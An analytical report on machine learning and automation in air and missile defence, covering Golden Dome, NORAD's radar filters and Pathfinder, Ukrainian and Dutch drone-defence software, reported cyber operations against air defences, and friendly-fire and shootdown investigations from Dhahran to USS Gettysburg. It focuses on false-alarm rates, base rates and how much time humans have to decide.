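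Guetlein wants AI to speed up decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* of September 2026, and other senior officers also see a key role for it in the command system. That could mean sorting tracks, recommending an interceptor or firing one, which carry very different risks. Major General Mark Piper, an operations officer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, went further and called for an automated network that detects threats and responds in milliseconds, according to *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. No person can approve an engagement that quickly, so if Piper meant firing, people could only set the rules beforehand. If he meant passing data between radars and launchers, the officer who decides could have more time.

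Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that Golden Dome's command system could later go to American forces overseas. Design choices made for Golden Dome may therefore be used where air traffic and threats are different.

Joint Task Force-Gold, a unit of about 100 people under US Northern Command, now has the task of protecting Golden Dome's networks. Its deputy commander, Colonel Kevin Stonerook, said in October 2026 that the unit plans to have initial cyber protection and passive anomaly detection in place by the end of the year, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. It is too early to say whether the task force will meet that deadline.

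"Passive" normally means that the software watches traffic and raises alarms without blocking anything, so the unit can count false alarms before letting it block traffic. But engineers will be adding sensors, weapons and software to this network for years. Each addition will create the kind of new but harmless activity that Sommer and Paxson warned about, so the detector will need frequent retraining, and an intruder could hide in the traffic of a newly connected system.

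People also have to act on the alarms. The task force will hold a planning session in late October to settle the roles of Golden Dome's three main operations centres, according to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*.

The first stage of the system may be much smaller than the name suggests. Guetlein said in September that this stage, due by 2028, would protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or one aimed at the country's leadership, with the full version to follow by 2035. Defense Daily suggests that the first stage could largely consist of the existing interceptors in Alaska, with Patriot and other batteries added. In that case, much of the network would already exist, which would make its normal traffic easier to learn.

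### What unpublished test conditions hide

A successful intercept shows that the system recognised a hostile target. A test can measure the false alarm rate only if harmless aircraft are also present. A command system that wrongly labels 2% of harmless tracks hostile would produce no false alarms in an empty sky over a desert range. With 200 airliners and private aircraft on the screen, it would label about four of them hostile. None of the public accounts of the IBCS and Golden Dome tests gives the number of harmless aircraft in the air.

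Outsiders also do not know how much warning the crews had. Soldiers who expect a target from the north at two in the afternoon are likely to be more alert, and to check the software more carefully, than a crew in the last hour of a night watch. The accounts omit how many attempts the organisers called off before the one they counted, and whether anyone attacked the network during the engagement.

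Some of this secrecy is justified, as it is for radar recordings. The Pentagon went further with Golden Dome. In 2025 it forbade officials to talk about the programme, according to Novelly, and it has still not published the design. Officials with the right clearance can read DOT&E's classified findings, but independent researchers have only short public verdicts, such as the one on LTAMDS. Those verdicts are valuable because DOT&E neither builds nor buys the weapons.

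The case for secrecy is much weaker for DASH. The Air Force ran DASH-3 at an unclassified site with unclassified data so that companies and allies could take part. It could publish the number of plans, the scores of all seven programs without the companies' names, and the judges' rules for deciding whether a plan was valid. Outsiders could then work out how much of the gap between 97% and 48% came from better software and how much from comparing the best program with people doing unfamiliar work.

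## Systems in use and on order

North America's air defence already uses software that includes machine learning, and Ukraine is linking radars, cameras and interceptor drones with similar software. Governments describe the purpose of these systems and makers describe their capabilities, but they rarely publish error rates. American officials have explained one simple radar filter in unusual detail, because a change to it led them to shoot down three objects that were probably harmless.

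### NORAD's radar filter

In early 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across Alaska, Canada and the continental United States before an American fighter shot it down on 4 February. By 12 February fighters had shot down three more objects, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. General Glen VanHerck, then commander of NORAD, explained the increase in detections at a briefing that evening (Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). Radars pick up so much slow-moving clutter that operators set "velocity gates" to remove echoes below a chosen speed. After the balloon, NORAD adjusted some gates so that small, slow objects would stay on the screen.

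A radar measures only how fast an object is moving towards or away from it. A balloon drifting at 30 metres a second, at 60 degrees to the line of sight, therefore registers at 15 metres a second. A speed gate that discards anything slower than 20 metres a second removes the balloon, and lowering the gate to 10 keeps it, along with any bird that registers at the same speed.

The gate is therefore a threshold, much like the one in an intrusion detector. In a hypothetical month, one hostile balloon and 2,000 harmless slow objects pass through an area. The old gate keeps 1% of the harmless objects and has a 10% chance of keeping the balloon, while the new gate keeps 20% and has a 90% chance. With the new gate, operators are nine times as likely to see the balloon, but they have 400 harmless objects to sort instead of 20, so the hostile share of what they see falls by more than half.

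Officials described the same trade-off without numbers. A NORAD general told Canada's parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that a lower gate brings more false contacts, such as birds or dust in the wind. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, told PBS that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators. President Biden said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects and attributed the extra sightings partly to the radar changes, according to The American Presidency Project.

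People made every decision after detection, and for the Lake Huron object they had most of a day. NORAD first detected it at 16:45 on 11 February. Fighters arrived at 19:04 but could not find it before dark, and the radar operators lost it too. An intermittent contact, probably the same object, appeared overnight, and a fighter shot it down the next afternoon. VanHerck could have ordered fire himself if the object had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. It did neither, and he judged it posed no military threat, so the decision went to the president. The government said it shot the object down because nobody could identify it, it had passed near sensitive sites and it might endanger airliners.

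More time brought little more information. On the first evening the fighters had no data link to the ground radars in that area. The objects were small and drifted with the wind while the pilots flew past much faster, and VanHerck would not call them balloons. According to the White House (2023), the intelligence services judged a few days later that all three were most likely private, recreational or research balloons. Task & Purpose reported that search teams recovered no debris, so nobody has confirmed this. Three cases are also too few to show much about what else the new setting brought onto the screens. Even if they were a random sample, finding no hostile objects among the three would be compatible with a true hostile share of up to 63%.

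A reporter asked why NORAD had not changed the gates earlier, since the administration had briefed Congress on Chinese balloons the previous August. VanHerck answered that NORAD had not seen a need. The old gates suited the bombers and missiles that people expected, but they filtered out slow balloons. Because the gates were fixed rules, NORAD's staff could lower one within days and explain the change in a sentence, whereas a learned model would have needed examples of slow balloons and a new round of tests.

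### Machine learning at NORAD

NORAD's Pathfinder program applies machine learning to radar data, including weak echoes, that the radars otherwise discard as clutter, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*. When VanHerck presented the program in 2021, Air Force Times (2021) described it as combining military, commercial and government sensors.

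The figures for the size of NORAD's streaming data warehouse come from the supplier's side. BigDataWire's *Preventing the Next 9/11 Goal of NORAD’s New Streaming Data Warehouse* (2021) gives about 1,000 data sources and more than five billion new "objects" a day, which must be data records rather than aircraft. A program that judged each record separately, with a false alarm rate of one in a million, would raise 5,000 false alarms a day. Grouping the records into tracks would reduce that number.

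Pathfinder's best-known result comes from a test on old data. In 2015 a man flew a gyrocopter, a very small rotor aircraft, to the grounds of the US Capitol, and the sensors in use that day did not identify it. VanHerck said in The Watch, a magazine of US Northern Command, that Pathfinder later detected it in the recordings. The analysts knew the gyrocopter was there, and the test gives little information about precision without a count of the birds and clouds that Pathfinder flagged in the same recordings.

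American forces in the Middle East have since used Pathfinder's algorithms to identify drones. Birds, weather and civil traffic differ there, so error rates measured in North America would not carry over. Pathfinder probably played only a small part in the events of February 2023. A month later, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that VanHerck still described machine learning for threat detection as something he wanted eventually. He complained that the armed forces focused too much on linking sensors to shooters and too little on getting information to decision-makers, and he was not asking for a weapon that fires by itself.

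NORAD's newer command system, which the US Air Force calls Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), replaces older command software, brings together many data feeds and proposes courses of action for leaders to choose from. The Air Force had delivered it to every NORAD air defence sector by September 2024 and planned to extend it to higher headquarters, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024).

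Three official accounts mention machine learning in Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2): one by the U.S. Air Force, the Western Air Defense Sector's *WADS rolls out new cloud-based command and control system* and the Government of Canada's *Canadian Air Defence Sector introduces new cloud-based command-and-control system* (2024). They use almost the same sentence, so they amount to a single claim, that the system improves awareness and leads to faster, higher-quality decisions. They don't specify whether machine learning sorts radar echoes, labels tracks or ranks the courses of action. *Air Force Cloud-Based Command and Control Takes Flight*, by SAIC, which helped to build CBC2, stresses a more modest feature, the automatic exchange of data between networks with different levels of secrecy. This exchange doesn't require machine learning and could by itself save a battle manager a good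 deal of time.

### Ukraine's networks

Unlike NORAD, Ukraine faces many real attackers every night. Prime Minister Sergii Koretskyi said that Russia launched 2,100 jet-propelled drones and 136 missiles in the first three weeks of September 2026, or about 100 jet drones a day. Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to airliners since 2022, but its own drones still need protection from friendly fire.

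The higher base rate makes each alarm more likely to be correct. When one of the sensors in the earlier example classifies a track as hostile, it is right 17% of the time if 1% of tracks are hostile, but 95% of the time if half are. Software that performs very well in Ukraine can therefore still raise mostly false alarms over a country at peace.

Part of Ukraine's warning comes from a network of microphones that pick up the engine noise of low-flying drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed. A classifier compares the frequencies in the sound with recordings of known engines. The software finds the drone's position by comparing when the sound reaches each microphone. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if it reaches one microphone a second before another, the drone is about 340 metres closer to the first. That places the drone on a curve that passes between the two. A third microphone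 gives another curve, and the drone is near the point where the curves cross.

Microphones are cheap, send out nothing that an attacker could detect, and can hear a drone that hills hide from radar. But sound takes nearly nine seconds to travel three kilometres, during which a propeller drone at 50 metres a second moves about 440 metres. A jet drone at 140 metres a second would move more than 1,200 metres. The jet engine also sounds different from the engines in older recordings, and Russia's jet drones fly high, which weakens the sound at the ground. These drones are a clear case of distribution shift caused by an opponent. Microphones give a warning and an approximate course, but the crew that fires still has to find the target by eye or with its own sensors.

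Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, combines reports from many kinds of sensor into one live picture, according to Marc Wietfeld, founder of the German robot maker ARX Robotics. He told Sonnewald, in *KI und Krieg* ("AI and war"), that Germany and NATO have nothing comparable. Wietfeld has seen Delta used in Ukraine, but his company is also developing a rival product with the arms maker Helsing. Delta informs decisions but does not itself fire weapons.

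Ukraine and NATO are developing a model to forecast where or when the enemy will use drones, and another to plan artillery fire, according to hartpunkt's *Ukraine und NATO entwickeln gemeinsame KI-Lösungen zur Drohnenabwehr und Feuerunterstützung* (2026). Commanders would presumably use the forecast to decide where to post crews, and would have hours rather than seconds to do so. The forecast's accuracy will be easy to overstate. If drones attack a region on 27 nights out of 30, a program that predicts an attack every night is right 90% of the time. The model has to be more accurate than simple rules such as "the same as last night", even after Russia notices that the defenders have moved.

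### Intelic's test and the launch decision

In 2025, most interceptor drones in Ukraine had human pilots, who used a monitor or video goggles to steer them into their targets (Associated Press, *Ukraine deploys low-cost interceptor drones to counter Russia's air attacks*, 2025). The cheapest cost about $1,000, and one maker says they destroy drones worth $10,000 to $300,000. Other companies want software to do the steering. One such program, Sky Hunter, takes tracks from radar, calculates a path and guides the interceptor once a person gives the command (Miroshnychenko, *Ukraine developing software for automatic interception of Shahed drones by FPV UAVs*, 2025). Its developers reported a successful trial on a training ground, before any use in combat.

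In late September 2026, Intelic, a Dutch company with a €30 million contract to upgrade Dutch air defences, combined more of these steps in a test at a disused airbase in the Netherlands (Military Times, *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield*, 2026). Its software, Nexus, used radars, cameras and other sensors from several companies to identify a mock target as an enemy attack. A reconnaissance drone then checked the target with image recognition. A person then decided to launch an AI-guided interceptor, which hit the target.

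Maurits Korthals Altes, Intelic's chief executive, said that the process could be fully autonomous and that a commander sometimes has only a few seconds to decide whether to fire at a jet drone. At 140 metres a second, such a drone covers 700 metres in five seconds. A person could press a button in that time but could hardly compare the video with the software's answer, and the reconnaissance drone might not arrive soon enough to provide any. The test used one mock target, and there is no mention in the account of an airliner, friendly drone or large bird that the software had to leave alone.

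The camera check is still a sensible design, because a camera and a radar are less likely to make the same mistake than two radars are. But it loses much of its value if the image classifier checks only for signs of a drone, since a friendly interceptor is also a drone.

Intelic is also supplying its software to Ukrainian forces, where it supplements Delta. Anika Kempter, an Intelic engineer, says that it takes minutes off the time between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. The claim comes from the maker but is plausible, because some units still pass on decisions by telephone or chat app. Since faster communication saves this time, the software could give the person who decides longer to do so instead of replacing them. Less than a year earlier, Intelic's Miel van den Brekel said in IO+'s *Intelic AI rewrites rules of drone warfare with unified command* (2025) that Nexus concentrated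 on simple, predictable automation to build trust before extending its abilities. However, soldiers' experience of the program flying a route reliably is not evidence that it can recognise an enemy.

### What Germany and the Pentagon want

*Deutsche Flugsicherung plant bundesweites Drohnenabwehrnetz* (Reddig, 2026) reports that Germany's air traffic control company, DFS, plans a national network against drones with the arms maker Hensoldt and Deutsche Telekom, and that AI is to support the platform. Die Zeit's AI-generated summary, marked as possibly containing errors, adds that the network would connect data from mobile-phone masts with equipment for detecting and stopping drones, and produce a picture of drones across the whole country.

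If the masts are to work as radars, the false alarm rate in Luo and colleagues' simulation would mean about 77,000 false alarms a day, assuming 10,000 birds a day at each of 1,000 sites. Hobby drones, which are mostly harmless, would add more alarms. A useful national picture therefore needs a way to recognise authorised flights as well as a good classifier. It also needs a rule on who may act on an alarm. Sonnewald reports that Germany's armed forces require a person to release a weapon, but DFS is a civilian body, and most of the sites it wants to protect are also civilian.

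The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which looks for commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies to offer a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" by 24 September 2026. Military Times reported that the software should combine radar, video, satellite images and secret intelligence reports into a current picture of space and missile threats. It should track objects that fly close together, which is difficult with existing tools, and show results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two.

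The software should normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. If such a burst arrives within a minute, the load is roughly 170 to 250 times normal. A large attack would probably cause such a burst, so a delay measured on a quiet day would be a poor guide to the delay during an attack.

The software is to attach confidence scores to its alerts. The alerts may go to an analyst who must approve them, to a person who can intervene but whose approval is not required, or to an automated process. The reported requirements give a figure for delay but not for calibration or false alarms. Bidders must show "significant" gains in accuracy over existing systems, but the reported requirements do not specify which kinds of error count.

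| System | What a person approves | On what information | In how much time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, Lake Huron object | Launching fighters, then shooting | Radar track, pilots' brief sightings | Most of a day |
| NORAD's CBC2 | One of several courses of action | Combined data feeds | Not stated |
| Delta | Whatever its users decide from the picture | Reports from many sensors | Not stated |
| Piloted interceptor drone | Steering until impact | Live video | The length of the flight |
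| Sky Hunter | The command to attack | Radar track on a panel | Not stated |
| Intelic's Nexus | The launch | Combined track and image-recognition result | Sometimes a few seconds |
| German drone network | Not stated | Combined drone picture | Not stated |
| Pentagon's threat software | The alert, a veto or nothing | Alert with a confidence score | Not stated |

In an automated process, people decide only the score above which an alert counts. Months before an attack, someone might set this threshold at 0.9, just as someone at NORAD once set the speed below which objects disappeared from the screen. A log of who set the threshold, when, and on what test data would let others judge the decision without adding work during the engagement.

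### Cyber attacks on air defences

The systems above depend on networks, and American officials now say fairly openly that they attack such networks, though some of their statements are much stronger than others.

| Operation | Reported effect on air defence | Who reports it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, June 2025 | Helped stop Iran from launching missiles at American aircraft | Several unnamed US officials | Earlier Israeli air strikes, stealth aircraft |
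| Venezuela, January 2026 | Disrupted radar and handheld radios | Officials, with hints from Trump | Jamming, bombs, poor maintenance |
| Iran, March 2026 | Disrupted communications and sensor networks | General Caine, on the record | Space operations, jamming, air strikes |

The 2025 case has the most technical detail. According to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*, American operators attacked a device elsewhere on a connected military network, perhaps a router or a server, instead of breaking into the fortified nuclear sites. Officials would not name the device, and The Record withheld further details at their request. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had publicly praised US Cyber Command for supporting the operation, but "support" can mean very little. One expert told DefenseScoop (2025) at the time that every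 operation has a cyber component, even if it only collects intelligence.

The evidence about Venezuela's power supply is much better than the evidence about its radars. After the raid to capture President Nicolás Maduro, Trump said that "a certain expertise" had turned off the lights of Caracas, and many reports described a cyber attack. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* collected videos of bullet holes, fires and oil leaks at three or more substations. Experts who saw the videos said the physical damage alone could explain the power cuts. A Venezuelan engineer said that only a few areas lost power, for a couple of hours, which fits broken equipment better than a switched-off control system.

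Cyber attacks on air defences are harder to confirm from public evidence than physical attacks, because bystanders can film a burning substation but not a computer that has stopped passing on radar tracks. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, by Louise Marie Hurel, notes that outsiders do not know how many of Venezuela's air defences worked before the raid. American aircraft could also have jammed the radars. A cyber attack may have contributed, but the public evidence is not enough to separate its effects from those of jamming or existing faults.

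In March 2026, at the start of a larger attack on Iran, General Caine said that space and cyber operations had disrupted the country's communications and sensor networks, according to Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). The Record called his remarks the most public acknowledgement so far of Cyber Command's role. As a named general, Caine is a stronger source than unnamed officials for the claim that an attack took place, but no better a source for its effect, because he belonged to the attacking side and did not distinguish the effects of cyber operations from those of space operations.

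If the report about 2025 is right, a detector that checked only a radar's messages could have missed the attack until they stopped arriving, because the intruder was in another device. A retired admiral told CyberScoop that it takes months to learn how a target's systems work. An anomaly detector trained during those months could learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal, the danger Mirsky and colleagues warned about.

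Lawfare argues that cyber operations have only a short time to make a difference once a war begins, but that may be enough against an air defence. American forces struck all three Iranian sites in less than half an hour, so a security team that needed an hour to confirm an alarm would have finished after the attack.

These accounts concern ordinary equipment, so a defender with limited money should probably look there first. None of them describes an attack on a learned model, such as false data designed to fool a classifier.

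### What wartime reports leave out

Suppose an armed force tries to disrupt enemy radars in ten operations and succeeds in four. If its officials discuss only the successes, the public hears of four attempts and four successes. Manufacturers are similarly selective when they invite journalists to a test they expect to go well. The figures for Russian launches in September are more neutral, but they cannot show how well Ukraine's defences worked without the number of interceptions.

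The defending side also has reasons to mislead. A government may prefer to blame a foreign cyber attack for a failure caused by its own neglect. Maduro blamed a huge power cut in 2019 on a US cyber attack, while most experts blamed the decay of the grid and a fire that destroyed power lines, according to Hurel. Iran and Venezuela have no interest in telling the next attacker which of their radars stopped working.

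Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. The story of the cyber blackout in Caracas grew from one remark by Trump, one by Caine and a report that cited anonymous sources, which other outlets then repeated. Further articles based on these sources add no independent evidence. Official confirmation can also lack substance. Cyber Command's statement about Venezuela in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) is nearly identical to the one it gave The Record about Iran. In both, the command says it is proud to support the operation and ready to follow orders, but does not mention radar.

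## Investigations of accidents and false alarms

Accident investigators can often compare what a radar recorded with what its crew believed. In some of the cases below, the equipment supplied wrong data, and in others people misread correct data. Most of these systems followed fixed rules written by programmers, and no published inquiry into them has blamed a learned model. The cases still matter for machine learning because a learned classifier depends on the same clocks, radars and data links, and its users have just as little time to decide.

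### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there was running but never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) confirmed the Army's finding that rounding in the battery's computer had caused the failure.

After a first detection, Patriot predicts where the missile will appear next and processes only echoes from a small area around that point. This area, the range gate, works like the gates described earlier for trackers. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer then had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers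 held only 24 bits. Cutting off the remaining digits makes each tenth too short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error grows to

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

This matches GAO's figures:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
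| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts in the last column correspond to a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. At either speed the battery was far past its limit. Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours, and this battery had been running for more than 100. The software presumably combined times that it had converted with different precision, because an identical error in both times would have cancelled out.

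Israeli crews had found the problem two weeks earlier. They attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do, fearing the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the US Army received Israeli data showing a shift of 20% after eight hours. Army officials released a correction on 16 February, but they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

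Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. The crew had no reason to do so, because the screen is empty both when the radar searches the wrong area and when there is nothing to detect. The missing check was a simple extrapolation from the Israeli figures. A gate that shifts by 20% in eight hours shifts by 50% in 20 hours.

Patriot's designers expected it to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and to move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in place and faced missiles more than twice as fast as those targets. Distribution shift can therefore cause failures even in software that was not trained on data.

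### A missile battery with the wrong bearing

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation.

Iran's civil aviation investigators concluded that the crew had moved their mobile launcher without realigning it with north, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. With an error of that size, an aircraft 10 kilometres away would appear at least 15 kilometres from its true position. Its apparent course would also be turned by the same angle, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran from another direction, and the operator took it for a cruise missile.

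Distance, height and speed would still have been correct, and the false track would have moved as smoothly as the real one. An anomaly detector that examined only this radar's data might therefore have found nothing wrong. Comparing the track with civil radar, or with the usual route out of the airport, would have shown the error at once.

According to the Iranian investigators, the operator tried to check the target by reporting it to a command centre, but the message did not get through. Although he had orders not to fire without approval, he launched a missile less than three minutes after the airliner had taken off and a second about 30 seconds later.

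This account comes from Iran, whose own forces fired and which published little of the evidence behind it. A Canadian forensic team found no sign that the attack was premeditated, but it held Iran's senior officials responsible for leaving the airspace open to airliners that night. Closing it would have protected the passengers from any error by the launcher or its crew.

### Patriot's wrong labels in 2003

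On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White in an American F/A-18. In a third incident, described in Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

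According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, not just the few Iraq might have had. The Tornado did not answer the IFF challenge. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they believed a missile was heading towards them.

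According to The Register (2004), a British minister's report linked the accident to the failed IFF and to inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology. Patriot also made the label easy to accept. It displays the computer's conclusions as icons, as MIT Technology Review explains, and an icon does not show how loose the criteria behind it are.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its classified review. According to SpaceNews, the board found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. It also criticised the identification equipment and the lack of a way to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. These faults are connected, because giving an operator a larger part in the decision would hardly protect a Tornado crew if the operator still had only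 one radar, no transponder signal and a minute to decide.

Real threats were rare compared with friendly flights, which made matters worse. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mislabelled only one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false threats alongside nine real ones. Yet the Army had spent 12 years preparing crews mainly for the missiles. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that some of the skills needed to follow all the other aircraft had atrophied. This supports Hawley's account of crews unprepared to supervise the system.

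The board already knew about all of this. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board's puzzlement that the deficiency "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

### The missing friendly replies on USS Gettysburg

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area.

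Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the network aircraft use to report their positions and identities, had failed for about three hours that evening. The Houthis had responded to American air strikes sooner than expected, and commanders had sent some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships instead. Gettysburg's crew thought every friendly aircraft had landed, and they labelled the two approaching jets "unknown".

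The IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it sometimes displayed old data or failed to match replies to tracks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift in the combat information centre changed while the jets were on their way back, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.

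Anyone unaware of a fault in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system could badly misjudge what a missing reply means. Suppose an approaching track has a 20% chance of being hostile. If IFF works, a friendly jet fails to reply one time in 100 and a missile never replies, so silence raises the chance to 96%. If a fault hides half of all friendly replies, the same silence raises it only to 33%.

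In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, writes that IFF replies, the aircraft's own Link 16 reports and identifications based on its radar emissions could all get stuck in the same part of the ship's software, so three apparently independent checks depended on one program. He says one operator recognised the jet from its emissions and reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the report never arrived. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its findings. Those findings confirm the problems with IFF and Link 16, but published accounts of them do not mention the operator's lost report.

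The Navy's investigators still laid most of the blame on people. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their conclusion that crews across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. Someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and the group's lawyer had noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile. Yet the officer on watch for the group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. According to Breaking Defense, the investigators also criticised over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, so the people who needed to interrupt each other had little practice working together.

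People who had all the information in front of them judged afterwards that there had been "enough information", but on the night it was scattered across several ships and screens. The short public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) is even more one-sided. It lists poor joint training, weak cohesion and colleagues' failure to speak up, but leaves out IFF and Link 16. However, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other types of ship, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg uses.

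### Correct data aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. It carried an earlier version of Aegis, and Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the data the system recorded with the crew's reports.

| | First reports | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
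| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the civil air corridor | Inside it |
| Transponder | Military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Civil code throughout |

The first three rows come from Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, which compares the Pentagon's initial account with Fogarty's findings. The last row comes from Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

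Aegis had measured the airliner's flight correctly. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew misinterpreted the data and that the captain ordered two missiles launched when the aircraft was nine miles away. Fogarty attributed the misinterpretation to stress and an unconscious tendency to make the evidence fit the attack that people expected. This is almost the opposite of the automation bias in the laboratory experiments, because an operator who had believed the computer would have seen an airliner gaining height.

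According to a later explanation, the software may have contributed to the confusion about height by reusing a track number. Vincennes and another American ship, USS Sides, had each given the airliner a number, and the system kept the one from Sides. It then assigned Vincennes's number to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone on Vincennes who asked about the old number would have heard that the target was losing height. Nobody has proved that this caused the captain's mistake, but it shows how two people can be discussing different aircraft even when each track is accurate.

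USS Sides provided the best independent check, but its crew, who had tracked the same aircraft, judged it non-hostile only seconds before Vincennes fired. About seven minutes passed between the aircraft's take-off and the missile launch, and for most of that time the captain of Vincennes also had to deal with the gunboats.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that after the downing of Iran Air Flight 655, the Pentagon decided to change the displays and test Aegis operators psychologically, but disciplined nobody. It even withdrew an administrative censure that a commander had reported, according to the endorsements at the front of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Changing the displays was sensible, because an operator could tell whether an aircraft was climbing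 only by comparing successive altitude readings, while an arrow would have shown it at a glance.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack on Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. The American military command for the region blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in a statement reported in JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says*. Readers could easily take that phrase to mean a missile battery in automatic mode.

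Press reports soon suggested that a human pilot had shot down the three US F-15Es. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the jets. Ryan reports in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that sources gave Air & Space Forces Magazine a similar account, which officials had not confirmed. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also attributes the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter.

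If these reports are correct, the case shows that not every shootdown of friendly aircraft can be blamed on automation, though software may still have contributed to this one. According to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, which repeats the Journal's report at third hand, the Kuwaitis declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. If a ground station gave the pilot that label, he would have been the last person in a chain that began with a computer. He might also have seen for himself that the aircraft were not drones.

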